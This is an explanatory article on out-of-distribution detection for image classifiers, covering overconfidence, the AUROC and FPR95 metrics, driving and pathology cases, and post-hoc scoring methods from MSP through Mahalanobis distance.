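# Out-of-distribution detection in image classifiers and progressive self-knowledge distillation

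## Why an image classifier must recognise unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The list might hold ten everyday objects, a thousand animals and products, or two subtypes of lung cancer. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled pictures. Because a classifier can only choose from its list, it gives one of those labels even to a picture of something that is not on the list.

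Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the branch of machine learning that aims to flag unfamiliar images, so that the system around the classifier can do something other than accept its label. The usual method gives each image a detection score, which should be high for familiar images and low for unfamiliar ones.

### How a picture becomes a label

The network first converts the pixels into a long list of numbers, its features, which respond to patterns such as fur, wheels or edges at a certain angle. The last layer holds one set of weights per class. It multiplies the features by those weights and adds up the products, which gives each class a raw number, the logit. Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Mining the Shadows*, write the logit of class $y$ for image $x$ as $f_y(x) = w_y^\top \Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ stands for the features and $w_y$ for the weights. The softmax function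 then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_y(x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

The classifier returns the class with the largest $p_y(x)$, and people usually read that largest value as the network's confidence.

Take a classifier with three classes: dog, cat and horse. A clear photograph of a dog might produce logits of 9, 7 and 5, which softmax converts to 86.7% dog, 11.7% cat and 1.6% horse. Now feed in a fox. It has fur and pointed ears but matches none of the classes well, so the logits might come out at 4, 2 and 0. Softmax again gives 86.7% dog. Only the gaps between the logits affect the result; the overall level, which fell by five for every class, cancels out of the fraction. (Several detection scores go back to the raw logits for this reason.)

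A classifier trained on dogs, cats and horses has no output for "none of these". Its probabilities for the three classes must sum to one, so when it is shown a fox, it still has to divide all the probability among them. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y(x)$ for a picture $x$ with correct class $y$, averaged over the training pictures. Minimising it raises the probability of the right label for dogs, cats and horses, but the loss has no term for foxes, so the network's output for a fox is a by-product of training on the other three animals.

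### Confidence far from the training data

In ReLU networks, a very common family, confidence eventually rises towards 100% rather than falling as images get further from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

A ReLU network is one whose internal units output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Such a network is a patchwork of linear pieces: it divides the space of all possible inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Pick almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. The input travels outwards along a straight line. Each region is convex, so a line that has left a region cannot re-enter it, and beyond some distance the line must stay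 in one region for good. From there on the logits are

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

with $v_k$ and $a_k$ fixed. One class has the steepest slope, and its lead over every other class grows without limit. Softmax converts leads into probabilities quickly: with two classes, a lead of 2 already means 88% and a lead of 7 means 99.9%.

The proof assumes only that no two classes have identical slopes $v_k$ within a region, and identical slopes are very unlikely in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling, a popular remedy for overconfidence that divides all the logits by a constant, does not change the result, because the largest logit's lead over the others still grows without limit.

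Hein and colleagues concede that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. They therefore tried the construction on random images. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, multiplying the pixel values by a median factor of about 8 was enough to reach 99.9% confidence. They then clipped the values to the allowed range, and 99.9% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence.

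The results on unscaled pictures matter more in practice. The same network averaged 0.949 confidence on its own test photographs, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.825 on smoothed random noise, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs was narrow. The gap was much wider for a network that classifies handwritten digits, which averaged 0.99 on digits and only 0.46 on noise, making noise easy to spot.

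Other designs are less confident far from the training data. Hein and colleagues showed that a radial basis function network gives every class nearly the same probability there, because its outputs fade with distance from the training examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the output of an ordinary network and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the data. These guarantees don't cover a photograph of a fox, whose pixels, colours and textures are much like those of the dog photographs, so a network that has them could still be 87% confident that the fox is a dog.

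### New classes, changed conditions

Researchers call an image in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source and classes as the training images, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source. This definition of OOD covers two situations that call for different responses.

An image can be unfamiliar to a classifier in two ways. It may show a new class, such as a fox when the classifier has no fox label, so every label the classifier can give is wrong. It may also show a familiar class under new conditions, such as a dog in fog or a tumour on a slide from another hospital's scanner. The correct label is then still available, and the classifier may well choose it. Most benchmarks count only new classes as out-of-distribution (OOD), so a high score on them doesn't establish how a detector handles familiar classes under new conditions.

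In October 2024, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an evaluation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software. It is investigating whether the software fails to detect that poor visibility has degraded the system, and to warn the driver. The file lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis but has not yet concluded that the software is defective. Sriram and Shepardson reported that in many of the crashes the software also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. By Tesla's own analysis, according to Reuters' *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, an updated degradation detector might have affected three of the incidents.

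Images of new classes are called near-OOD if they closely resemble the training classes and far-OOD if they plainly differ from them. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, sorted test images this way for object detectors, which are networks that draw a box around each object and name it. The known classes included dog, cat, horse and television, and the paper counted foxes, bears, zebras and laptops as near. The detectors found near objects more easily than far ones, but also confused near objects with known classes more often. There is no sharp border between near and far, and different test sets separate them differently.

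### The threshold, and what to do with a flag

The system flags an image as OOD if its detection score falls below a threshold; otherwise it accepts the image and uses the label. The threshold is usually set so that 95% of ID images pass, which means the detector is expected to flag the other 5%. Choosing the threshold this way requires only ID images, which is useful because nobody can collect examples of everything that might turn up.

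When a classifier flags an input as unfamiliar, the response depends on the application. The system can abstain from labelling the input, rely on another source of information, such as the redundant sensors that Hein and colleagues mention for self-driving cars, or ask a person, such as a doctor who checks the diagnosis. These options differ greatly in how long they take and how much harm a false alarm can do. A laboratory can set a slide aside until the next day, but a car travelling at 45 miles per hour must respond immediately, and an emergency stop for a harmless plastic bag can cause a crash.

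### Two ways to grade a detector

The two most widely used metrics depend only on how the scores rank the images. For example, if a test contains 20 ID images and five OOD images, we can sort all 25 by score and count how many ID images score higher than each OOD image.

| OOD image | ID images above it | ID images below it | Outcome at the 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 8 | 12 | accepted |
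| Zebra | 15 | 5 | accepted |
| Bear | 18 | 2 | accepted |
| Lorry | 19 | 1 | flagged |
| Random noise | 20 | 0 | flagged |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image scores above a random OOD image. There are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs, and the ID image scores higher in 8 + 15 + 18 + 19 + 20 = 80 of them, so the AUROC is 80%. Random scoring would give 50% on average, and a perfect ranking would give 100%.

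FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD images that the system accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so a lower value is better. Here, 95% is 19 of the 20 ID images, so the threshold is the 19th-highest ID score. Three of the five OOD images (the fox, the zebra and the bear) score above it, which gives an FPR95 of 60%.

The two metrics are sensitive to different changes in the ranking. If the fox moves to the top, above every ID image, the AUROC drops to 72% while the FPR95 stays at 60%. If the bear instead moves down one place, past the 19th ID image, the AUROC barely changes (81%) but the FPR95 falls to 40%. A detector can therefore have a decent AUROC and a very poor FPR95. When Hein and colleagues used plain softmax confidence to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, the AUROC was 85% but the FPR95 was 78%,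 meaning that almost four in five house numbers were accepted as CIFAR-10 photographs.

FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar (OOD) images that a detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar (ID) images. The name is easy to misread because a false positive in everyday speech is a false alarm, so readers expect the metric to count ID images flagged by mistake. Denipitiyage and colleagues make this error in their introduction, where they write that the best detectors on a standard benchmark wrongly flag about 30% of ID images, although their own definitions treat ID images as the positives. At the 95% threshold, every detector flags 5% of ID images. The 30% makes sense as the share of OOD images accepted as familiar.

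### When unfamiliar images are rare

Neither metric depends on how common OOD images are. In use, that is often what matters most.

Suppose a system processes 1,000,000 images, of which 1,000 are OOD. The threshold accepts 95% of ID images, and the FPR95, the share of OOD images wrongly accepted at that threshold, is 30%, which is good by current standards. The detector flags 700 of the OOD images and misses 300. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 999,000 ID images, which is 49,950. Of the 50,650 flagged images, only about 1.4% are OOD.

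A better detector would hardly change this. Even with an FPR95 of zero, the system would catch all 1,000 OOD images but still raise 49,950 false alarms, so only about 2% of its flags would be right. The false alarms come from the convention of setting the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. An operator who wants fewer has to lower the threshold and let more unfamiliar images through, and neither the AUROC nor the FPR95 shows how many more the system would miss. If OOD images made up a tenth of the stream instead of a thousandth, about 61% of the original detector's flags would be right.

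The detector in the example still helps, because it lowers the share of OOD images from 1 in 1,000 among all images to about 1 in 3,200 among those it accepts. Whether that is worth 50,000 flags depends on who has to deal with them. A pathology laboratory that reads 1,000 slides a week would see about 50 false flags, which a person could review. A car camera that classifies ten frames a second would produce a false flag every two seconds on average, though they would probably come in clusters.

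### A driving case: Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car's software computed in the last seconds before the crash. It is probably the most detailed public record of a perception system failing to settle on a label.

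The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds, using lidar (a laser scanner), it changed the label to "other", its category for unknown objects. At 4.2 seconds it labelled her a vehicle again, then alternated between "vehicle" and "other" for more than a second. It changed the label to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, "other" at 1.5 and "bicycle" again at 1.2.

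Each time the label changed, the software erased the object's tracking history and lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It handled objects in the "other" category worst, assigning them no likely goal, treating them as stationary and ignoring them unless they were directly in the car's path. The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber told the investigators that it had built in this delay because it was concerned about false alarms.

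The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was that the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. That an OOD detector would have saved the victim is a fairly weak inference. The labels in the NTSB's timeline came from radar and lidar, not from a camera classifier. "Pedestrian" was one of the system's known classes, though its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software also did in effect flag the victim as unknown several times, first with more than five seconds left before impact, but it was not designed to respond cautiously to the flag.

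The investigation provides stronger evidence for fallbacks. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system drove. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with that braking active, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber also changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes. It told the NTSB that it estimated the revised system would have identified her correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). The person serving as the human fallback looked down six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it.

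A more recent example fits the subject even less well. Popa (2026), in *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*, reported that Tesla extended the hours of its Austin robotaxi service from 10pm to 11pm in October 2026. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, explained what still limits night driving: "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Potter, in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, describes the problem as one of contrast. Denipitiyage and colleagues cite the remark as a reason to work on OOD detection, but a kitten need not belong to an unfamiliar class, and if the cameras pick out no object, an OOD detector has nothing to score. Montoya and colleagues found the same gap in how researchers test object detectors. A standard network drew no box in 59% of the images in one unfamiliar set. AUROC and FPR95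 covered only the remaining images, so they could not penalise the network for missing those objects.

### A medical case: pathology slides

A pathology classifier must assign one of its listed diagnoses to each scan of stained tissue. If the list contains only the two main subtypes of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, the classifier will label a scan of a rare tumour as one or the other. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite this problem in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* to argue for a detector that lets the classifier abstain.

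According to one pathology study, most earlier work in the field tested easy cases, such as prostate cancer as in-distribution and healthy colon tissue as out-of-distribution. Hospitals face harder cases because tumours from different organs can look alike under the microscope, a single slide can mix familiar and unfamiliar tissue, and stains and scanners change the colours without changing the disease. The study's detector builds a reference for each known diagnosis from one example slide and a written description, then scores a new slide by its highest similarity to any reference. On more than 14,700 slides from five public collections, including rare diseases and near-out-of-distribution cases, which resemble the known diagnoses, it separated familiar from unfamiliar slides better than 40 existing methods did.

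This research test used archived slides and did not document a patient harmed by a misdiagnosis. It is good evidence that a detector can pick out many slides that a classifier should not label. Doctors would plausibly make fewer mistakes as a result, which is easier to believe here than in the car example because a pathologist has time to look at a flagged slide. But this is still an inference, and it depends on how many of the flags are false.

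## Detection scores from the classifier's outputs

For each image, a trained classifier computes a logit and a softmax probability for every class. The simplest detectors compute a detection score from these outputs without changing the network. Researchers call them post-hoc methods, and most take only a few lines of code to add. They differ mainly in how they treat the outputs for the classes that the classifier did not predict.

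### The 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, took the most obvious number, the largest softmax probability:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

This score is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the same paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

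Hendrycks and Gimpel did not think the maximum softmax probability was a trustworthy probability. Their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise 91% confidence on average, and their CIFAR-10 network averaged 80% on the photographs it got wrong. Such figures vary a lot between networks, and Hein and colleagues' digit network was far less confident on noise. The score is still useful for detection when it tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. If correct answers mostly score 99% and wrong ones mostly 80%, a threshold in between will separate many of them, even though 80% is far too high for a wrong answer.

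The score was tested on two tasks. The first was to separate the classifier's correct answers from its mistakes on ordinary test images, and the second was to separate those test images from unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar images came from other existing datasets. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 was tested on photographs of scenes, and a network trained on digits was tested on letters.

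MSP did better than its poor reputation suggested. Its AUROC for detecting misclassified images was 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. For separating the scene photographs from each of these datasets, it was 95% and 91%. With the digit network, MSP scored 96% against handwritten characters from other alphabets but 85% against printed letters. It did worst on text. A program that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper articles, averaged 93% confidence on words from blogs, and MSP separated the two sources with an AUROC of only 61%. Blog prose is fairly close to newspaper prose, so this was an early sign of how hard near-OOD inputs would be to detect.

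### ODIN: a higher temperature and an altered image

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, set out to widen the gap between the softmax scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. Their method, ODIN, makes two changes to MSP. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$S(x;T) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

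With $T = 1$, this score is MSP. The method's best-known result used $T = 1000$. A temperature that high makes all the classes almost equally probable, but it also changes how much each class other than the top one affects the score.

Suppose a classifier distinguishes dogs, cats, horses and lorries. A familiar dog photograph gets logits of (9, 7, 0, 0), because dogs look a bit like cats and nothing like lorries. An unfamiliar picture gets (9, 5.8, 5.8, 5.8). MSP is 0.881 for the dog photograph and 0.891 for the unfamiliar picture, so it wrongly ranks the unfamiliar picture as more familiar. At $T = 1$, the exponential function makes the score depend almost entirely on the logits closest to the largest one. The high cat logit therefore lowers the dog photograph's score considerably, while the large gap between the dog and lorry logits raises it by almost nothing. At $T = 1000$ the scores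 are 0.2513 and 0.2506, and the dog photograph correctly scores higher.

Liang, Li and Srikant explained this with a Taylor expansion. With $K$ classes and a large $T$,

$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K - \frac{1}{T}\sum_k [f_{\max}(x) - f_k(x)]}$$

so the score ranks images by the average gap between the top logit and the others. That average is 6.67 for the dog and 3.2 for the unfamiliar picture. At lower temperatures a further term lowers the score of images whose losing logits are widely spread, and the paper found that familiar images usually have the wider spread.

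ODIN's other change is to the picture itself. It computes how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel, then moves every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

The altered picture goes through the network again, and the detector uses the new score. All scores rise, but those of familiar images tend to rise more because they are more sensitive to changes in the pixels. The method adds a backward pass and a second forward pass for each image.

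The early gains were large, but they depended on the network and the test. With a DenseNet (a convolutional network, which scans the picture with small filters) trained on CIFAR-10, FPR95 against small crops of other photographs fell from 34.7% with MSP to 4.3%. With a Wide ResNet, it fell from 38.9% to 23.4%. On a harder test, in which a DenseNet learned 80 of CIFAR-100's classes and the other 20 served as unfamiliar, it fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

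Another problem is that the paper tuned $T$ and $\varepsilon$ separately for each unfamiliar dataset, choosing the settings that worked best on 1,000 held-out images from it. An operator rarely has a sample of the unfamiliar images the classifier will encounter. The paper reports that the choice of tuning images appears to matter little, but *Generalized ODIN* (2020) treated the dependence on them as a flaw and changed the search for $\varepsilon$ so that it needs only familiar images.

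### Maximum logit and energy

Large label lists cause a different difficulty for MSP. ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, includes more than a hundred breeds of dog. A perfectly ordinary terrier may get equally high logits for two similar breeds, and its MSP then cannot exceed 50%. The image looks unfamiliar only because its exact breed is hard to tell. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed skipping the softmax and using the largest logit:

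$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x)$$

On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes overlap little, the change barely raised the average AUROC, from 90.08% for MSP to 90.22%. On Places365, which has 365 types of scene, the average rose from 76.0% to 85.8%, but most of that gain came from artificial inputs. AUROC rose from 72% to 98% for computer-generated blobs but only from 61% to 64% for photographs of 69 scene types absent from training, and FPR95 on those photographs worsened slightly, from 88% to 89%. On ImageNet, the gains on real photographs were more even but smaller.

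Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, kept all the logits but combined them without dividing by their total:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

The name comes from physics, where a quantity of this form with a minus sign is called free energy. Low energy indicates a familiar input, so the detection score is the negative energy. The largest logit dominates the sum, so the score is a smoothed version of the maximum logit.

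The fault that Liu and colleagues wanted to mend shows up when the logarithm of MSP is written out:

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

Familiar images tend to have both a high top logit and a high energy score. The log of the MSP is the top logit minus the energy score, so these two useful signals largely cancel. In the paper's example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number have MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

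Across six unfamiliar datasets, the energy score cut the average FPR95 of a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 from 51.0% to 33.0%. It also did slightly better than ODIN (35.7%) and has no settings to tune. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and on photographs of textures it fell by three points.

### GEN and LogitGap

MSP uses only the largest class probability and ignores how the rest is divided among the other classes. Entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, takes that division into account, but *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) found that it does not significantly beat MSP on ordinary overconfident networks. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports a similar result for CIFAR-10 networks trained the standard way, where the two scores' AUROCs differed by about 0.2 points. When one class has nearly all the probability, the other probabilities are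 too small to affect the entropy much.

GEN, short for generalised entropy, amplifies those small probabilities. Xixi Liu and colleagues proposed it in 2023. With the probabilities sorted from largest to smallest and the top $M$ kept,

$$S_{\text{GEN}}(x) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m^{\gamma} (1 - p_m)^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and is typically 0.1. Raising a small number to the power 0.1 makes it much larger: 0.001 becomes about 0.5. Take two images with probabilities (0.90, 0.098, 0.001, 0.001) and (0.90, 0.034, 0.033, 0.033). MSP is 0.90 for both. GEN gives −2.57 and −2.91, so the image with a single plausible alternative ranks as more familiar than the one with three.

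LogitGap does something similar with logits. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that familiar images tend to have a higher top logit and lower remaining logits than unfamiliar ones, and defined the score as the top logit minus the mean of the rest:

$$S_{\text{LogitGap}}(x) = f_{\max}(x) - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k \neq \hat{y}} f_k(x)$$

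where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class. Their default version averages only over the highest-ranked fifth of the classes, because the logits of very unlikely classes mostly add noise. With CIFAR-10's ten classes that leaves two logits, and the score is simply the winner's lead over the runner-up.

The full version of LogitGap scores images by the same average gap that determines ODIN's ranking at a high temperature. Liang, Hou and colleagues prove that LogitGap does at least as well as the largest softmax probability once the temperature is above $2(K-1)$, and add that its advantage grows as the temperature rises further. The proof's conclusion is plausible, but the advantage must eventually shrink to zero rather than keep growing, because by the 2017 expansion, a high enough temperature makes the softmax score put any finite set of images with distinct average gaps in the same order as LogitGap.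 LogitGap's practical advantages over ODIN are that it needs no temperature and that its default version drops the noisy classes.

### Same gaps, different levels

The two sets of logits (6, 1, 0) and (3, −2, −3) show how the scores differ. Subtracting 3 from each logit in the first set gives the second.

| Score | (6, 1, 0) | (3, −2, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| ODIN, temperature step only, $T = 1000$ | 0.3346 | 0.3346 |
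| GEN, $\gamma = 0.1$, all three classes | −1.78 | −1.78 |
| LogitGap, all three classes | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Maximum logit | 6 | 3 |
| Energy | 6.01 | 3.01 |

MSP, GEN, LogitGap and ODIN's temperature step depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit does not change them. The maximum logit and energy scores shift by that constant.

Whether ignoring the shift loses useful information depends on its source. The weights that turn an image's features into a class's logit can be split into the average over all classes and a class-specific part. The average part adds the same amount to every logit, so the softmax cancels it. If unfamiliar images activate these shared features less than familiar ones do, the level of the logits is evidence of unfamiliarity, and MSP discards it. Liu and colleagues' house-number image seems to be an example. If the level instead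 varies between images for reasons unrelated to familiarity, it is noise, and removing it helps.

LogitGap is the top logit minus the average of all the logits, multiplied by $K/(K-1)$. Liang, Hou and colleagues report that the average logit is often about the same for familiar and unfamiliar images. On networks where that is true, subtracting it does not make detection worse.

The energy score relies on unfamiliar images having lower logits overall than familiar ones, and cross-entropy training does not determine whether they do. The loss depends only on the gaps between an image's logits, so adding the same number to all of them leaves it unchanged. Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the density of the training data, roughly how common images of that kind are, because training lowers the energy of familiar images. Training does tend to raise the correct logit, but nothing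 in the loss requires an unfamiliar image to have low logits overall, so whether the energy score works has to be tested on each network.

### What the comparisons find

The published results disagree more than one would expect for scores this simple. Each table cell gives the average FPR95, then the average AUROC, in percent.

| Score | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet (Liu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 (Liang, Hou and colleagues) |
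|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.0 / 90.9 | 37.2 / 89.8 |
| ODIN | 35.7 / 91.1 | 63.8 / 86.3 |
| Maximum logit | not tested | 48.2 / 89.9 |
| Energy | 33.0 / 91.9 | 48.3 / 90.0 |
| GEN | not tested | 41.0 / 90.3 |
| LogitGap | not tested | 34.9 / 90.6 |

Both columns concern the same ten classes, yet energy beats MSP by 18 points of FPR95 in one and loses by 11 in the other. ODIN goes from a close second to last place. The main reason is that MSP worked much better on the newer study's network. On house numbers, which both studies tested, energy had an FPR95 of about 35% each time, while MSP had 48% in the older study and 26% in the newer one. The studies also used partly different unfamiliar images, but this mattered less.

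All the AUROCs in the newer study except ODIN's are within a point of each other. The scores differ mainly in the lowest-scoring 5% of familiar images, which determine the FPR95 but have little effect on the AUROC. Small differences in AUROC are weak evidence in any case. When *Generative Cross-Entropy* repeated standard training on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds, the AUROC with house numbers as the unfamiliar images had a standard deviation of about three points for both MSP and entropy.

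In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) compared scores on six networks trained on ImageNet. Of the three oldest scores, MSP had the lowest FPR95 on a ResNet-50d (77.8%, against 86.1% for energy), energy had the lowest on MobileNetV3 (64.3%, against 75.0% for MSP), and maximum logit had the lowest on the Swin Transformer. They attribute this to how the scores treat a high runner-up logit, which raises the energy score, lowers MSP and has no effect on maximum logit. The right treatment depends on whether familiar or unfamiliar images have higher runner-up logits, which varies among the six networks. Their own method, ATLI, uses artificial outliers to choose which ranks of logit to include and whether to add or subtract each. Its average FPR95 was 47.8%.

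GEN averaged 50.5% across the six networks, compared with 54.5% for maximum logit, 56.4% for energy and 58.3% for MSP. It beat all three on every network except MobileNetV3. This counts against the idea that MSP's main fault is discarding the level of the logits, because GEN discards it too. On most of these networks, making better use of the classes the network didn't predict helped more than restoring the level.

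No detection score is safe to choose without testing it on the network in question. A change in training, including self-distillation, can improve detection with one score and worsen it with another.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong labels

Different scores have since proved best for Hendrycks and Gimpel's two tasks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, ranked 22 scores on both tasks, using networks trained on four small-image datasets. GEN and MSP were regularly among the best at detecting the classifier's own mistakes, both on a convolutional network and on a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another. On the convolutional network, energy and maximum logit did best for near-OOD images, but scores based on distances between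 features overtook them as the images became less familiar. On the transformer, no single family of scores did best for near-OOD images.

*VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) cites a stronger form of the same result from Xia and Bouganis, who found that many methods that beat MSP at detecting OOD images are worse at distinguishing the classifier's correct predictions from its errors.

The way the scores are calculated suggests why. Suppose a classifier gives a familiar photograph logits of (6, 5.8, 0), so it can barely choose between dog and cat. The MSP is only 0.55, which indicates that the label may well be wrong. But the energy score is 6.60, higher than the 6.01 of the clear-cut image with logits (6, 1, 0), because a strong second candidate adds to the sum. The high energy score correctly indicates that the photograph shows something familiar, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether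 to trust the label.

Most operators do want to know that, and the classifier's mistakes on familiar images can easily outnumber the unfamiliar images. In a stream of 1,000,000 images of which 1,000 are OOD, a classifier with 95% ID accuracy mislabels about 50,000 familiar images. Switching to a score that accepts 150 OOD images instead of 300 prevents 150 wrong labels. But if the new score also accepts one more percentage point of the classifier's mistakes on familiar images, it adds about 500 wrong labels.

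## Detection scores from internal features and combined signals

The scores described so far are all computed from the logits, which lack some of the information the network computed about the image. Other detectors use the features of the last hidden layer, from which the logits are computed, or combine signals from different parts of the network.

### What the logits leave out

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet computes 2,048 features for each image, then computes each of its 1,000 logits as a weighted sum of those features. The features can therefore change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. A network with 512 features and ten logits, one for each CIFAR-10 class, has at least 502 such directions.

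In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) describe earlier work in which researchers changed images heavily but let the features move only in directions that don't affect the logits. The resulting images looked like none of the training classes, yet the classifier's confidence stayed high.

However, the features do not contain all the information a detector needs. On BiT, a large convolutional network, Wang, Li and colleagues compared a score that used only the features with scores that used only the outputs. On photographs of textures, the feature score had an AUROC of 97.7%, compared with 86.9% for the best output score. On photographs of plant and animal species from iNaturalist, the feature score fell to 76.8%, while the best output score reached 93.0%. This feature score ignored class information, which probably hurt it on images that differ from the training classes only in fine detail.

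### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an image's features lie from those of the nearest class. The method first averages the training features of each class $c$ to get a mean $\mu_c$. It then computes one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how widely features scatter around their own class mean in each direction. A new image's score is

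$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\, (\Phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\Phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

The expression after the minimum is the squared Mahalanobis distance. Unlike Euclidean distance, it gives more weight to deviations in directions where training images vary little.

Suppose a network has only two features. Dog photographs average (0, 0) and cat photographs average (12, 0). Within each class, the first feature has a standard deviation of 3, the second has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the features vary independently.

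| New image | Features | Euclidean distance to dog mean | Mahalanobis distance to dog mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 / 3 = 1.33 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 / 0.5 = 4 |

Dog is the nearest class for both images by either measure. B is the more familiar image by Euclidean distance, but A is more familiar by Mahalanobis distance, with scores of −1.8 for A and −16 for B. This is because many dogs lie as far from the average dog as A does along the first feature, but almost none lie as far from it as B does along the second. The logits don't show that B is unusual. Dogs and cats differ only in the first feature, so a sensible last layer gives the second a weight of zero, and B gets exactly the logits of an average dog.

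With more features, the squared distance is a sum over the principal directions of the scatter, $\sum_i y_i^2/\lambda_i$. Here $y_i$ is the image's deviation from the class mean in direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training features in that direction.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that the distance detects anomalies mainly through the low-variance directions in feature space. In a CIFAR-10 network with 512 features, a classifier that used only the nine highest-variance directions was 94.1% accurate, as good as one that used all 512, while one that used the other 503 was only 20.5% accurate. But the 503 directions were better at detecting images of house numbers, with an AUROC of 94.05%, compared with 88.09% for the nine and 93.92% for the full distance. Measuring the distance from a single overall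 mean, without class information, also gave 93.92%.

This undermines the original justification for the method. Lee and colleagues reasoned that a softmax classifier is equivalent to a model in which each class forms a Gaussian cloud of the same shape, so they presented the score as a better measure of class membership. The score seems to work mainly by detecting deviations that have little to do with class. That would also explain why it combines well with ODIN, which depends on the classifier's outputs. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested a CIFAR-100 network on unfamiliar images not used for tuning and measured AUROCs of 68.2% for ODIN, 74.1% for their single-mean distance and 86.3% for the two together.

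The impressive 2018 results depended on more than the distance alone. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images for a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the distance alone had an FPR95 of 45.5%, compared with 67.5% for MSP and 13.5% for ODIN. The FPR95 fell to 3.6% only after Lee and colleagues added a small change to each picture's pixels, as in ODIN, and used a weighted sum of distances from many layers.

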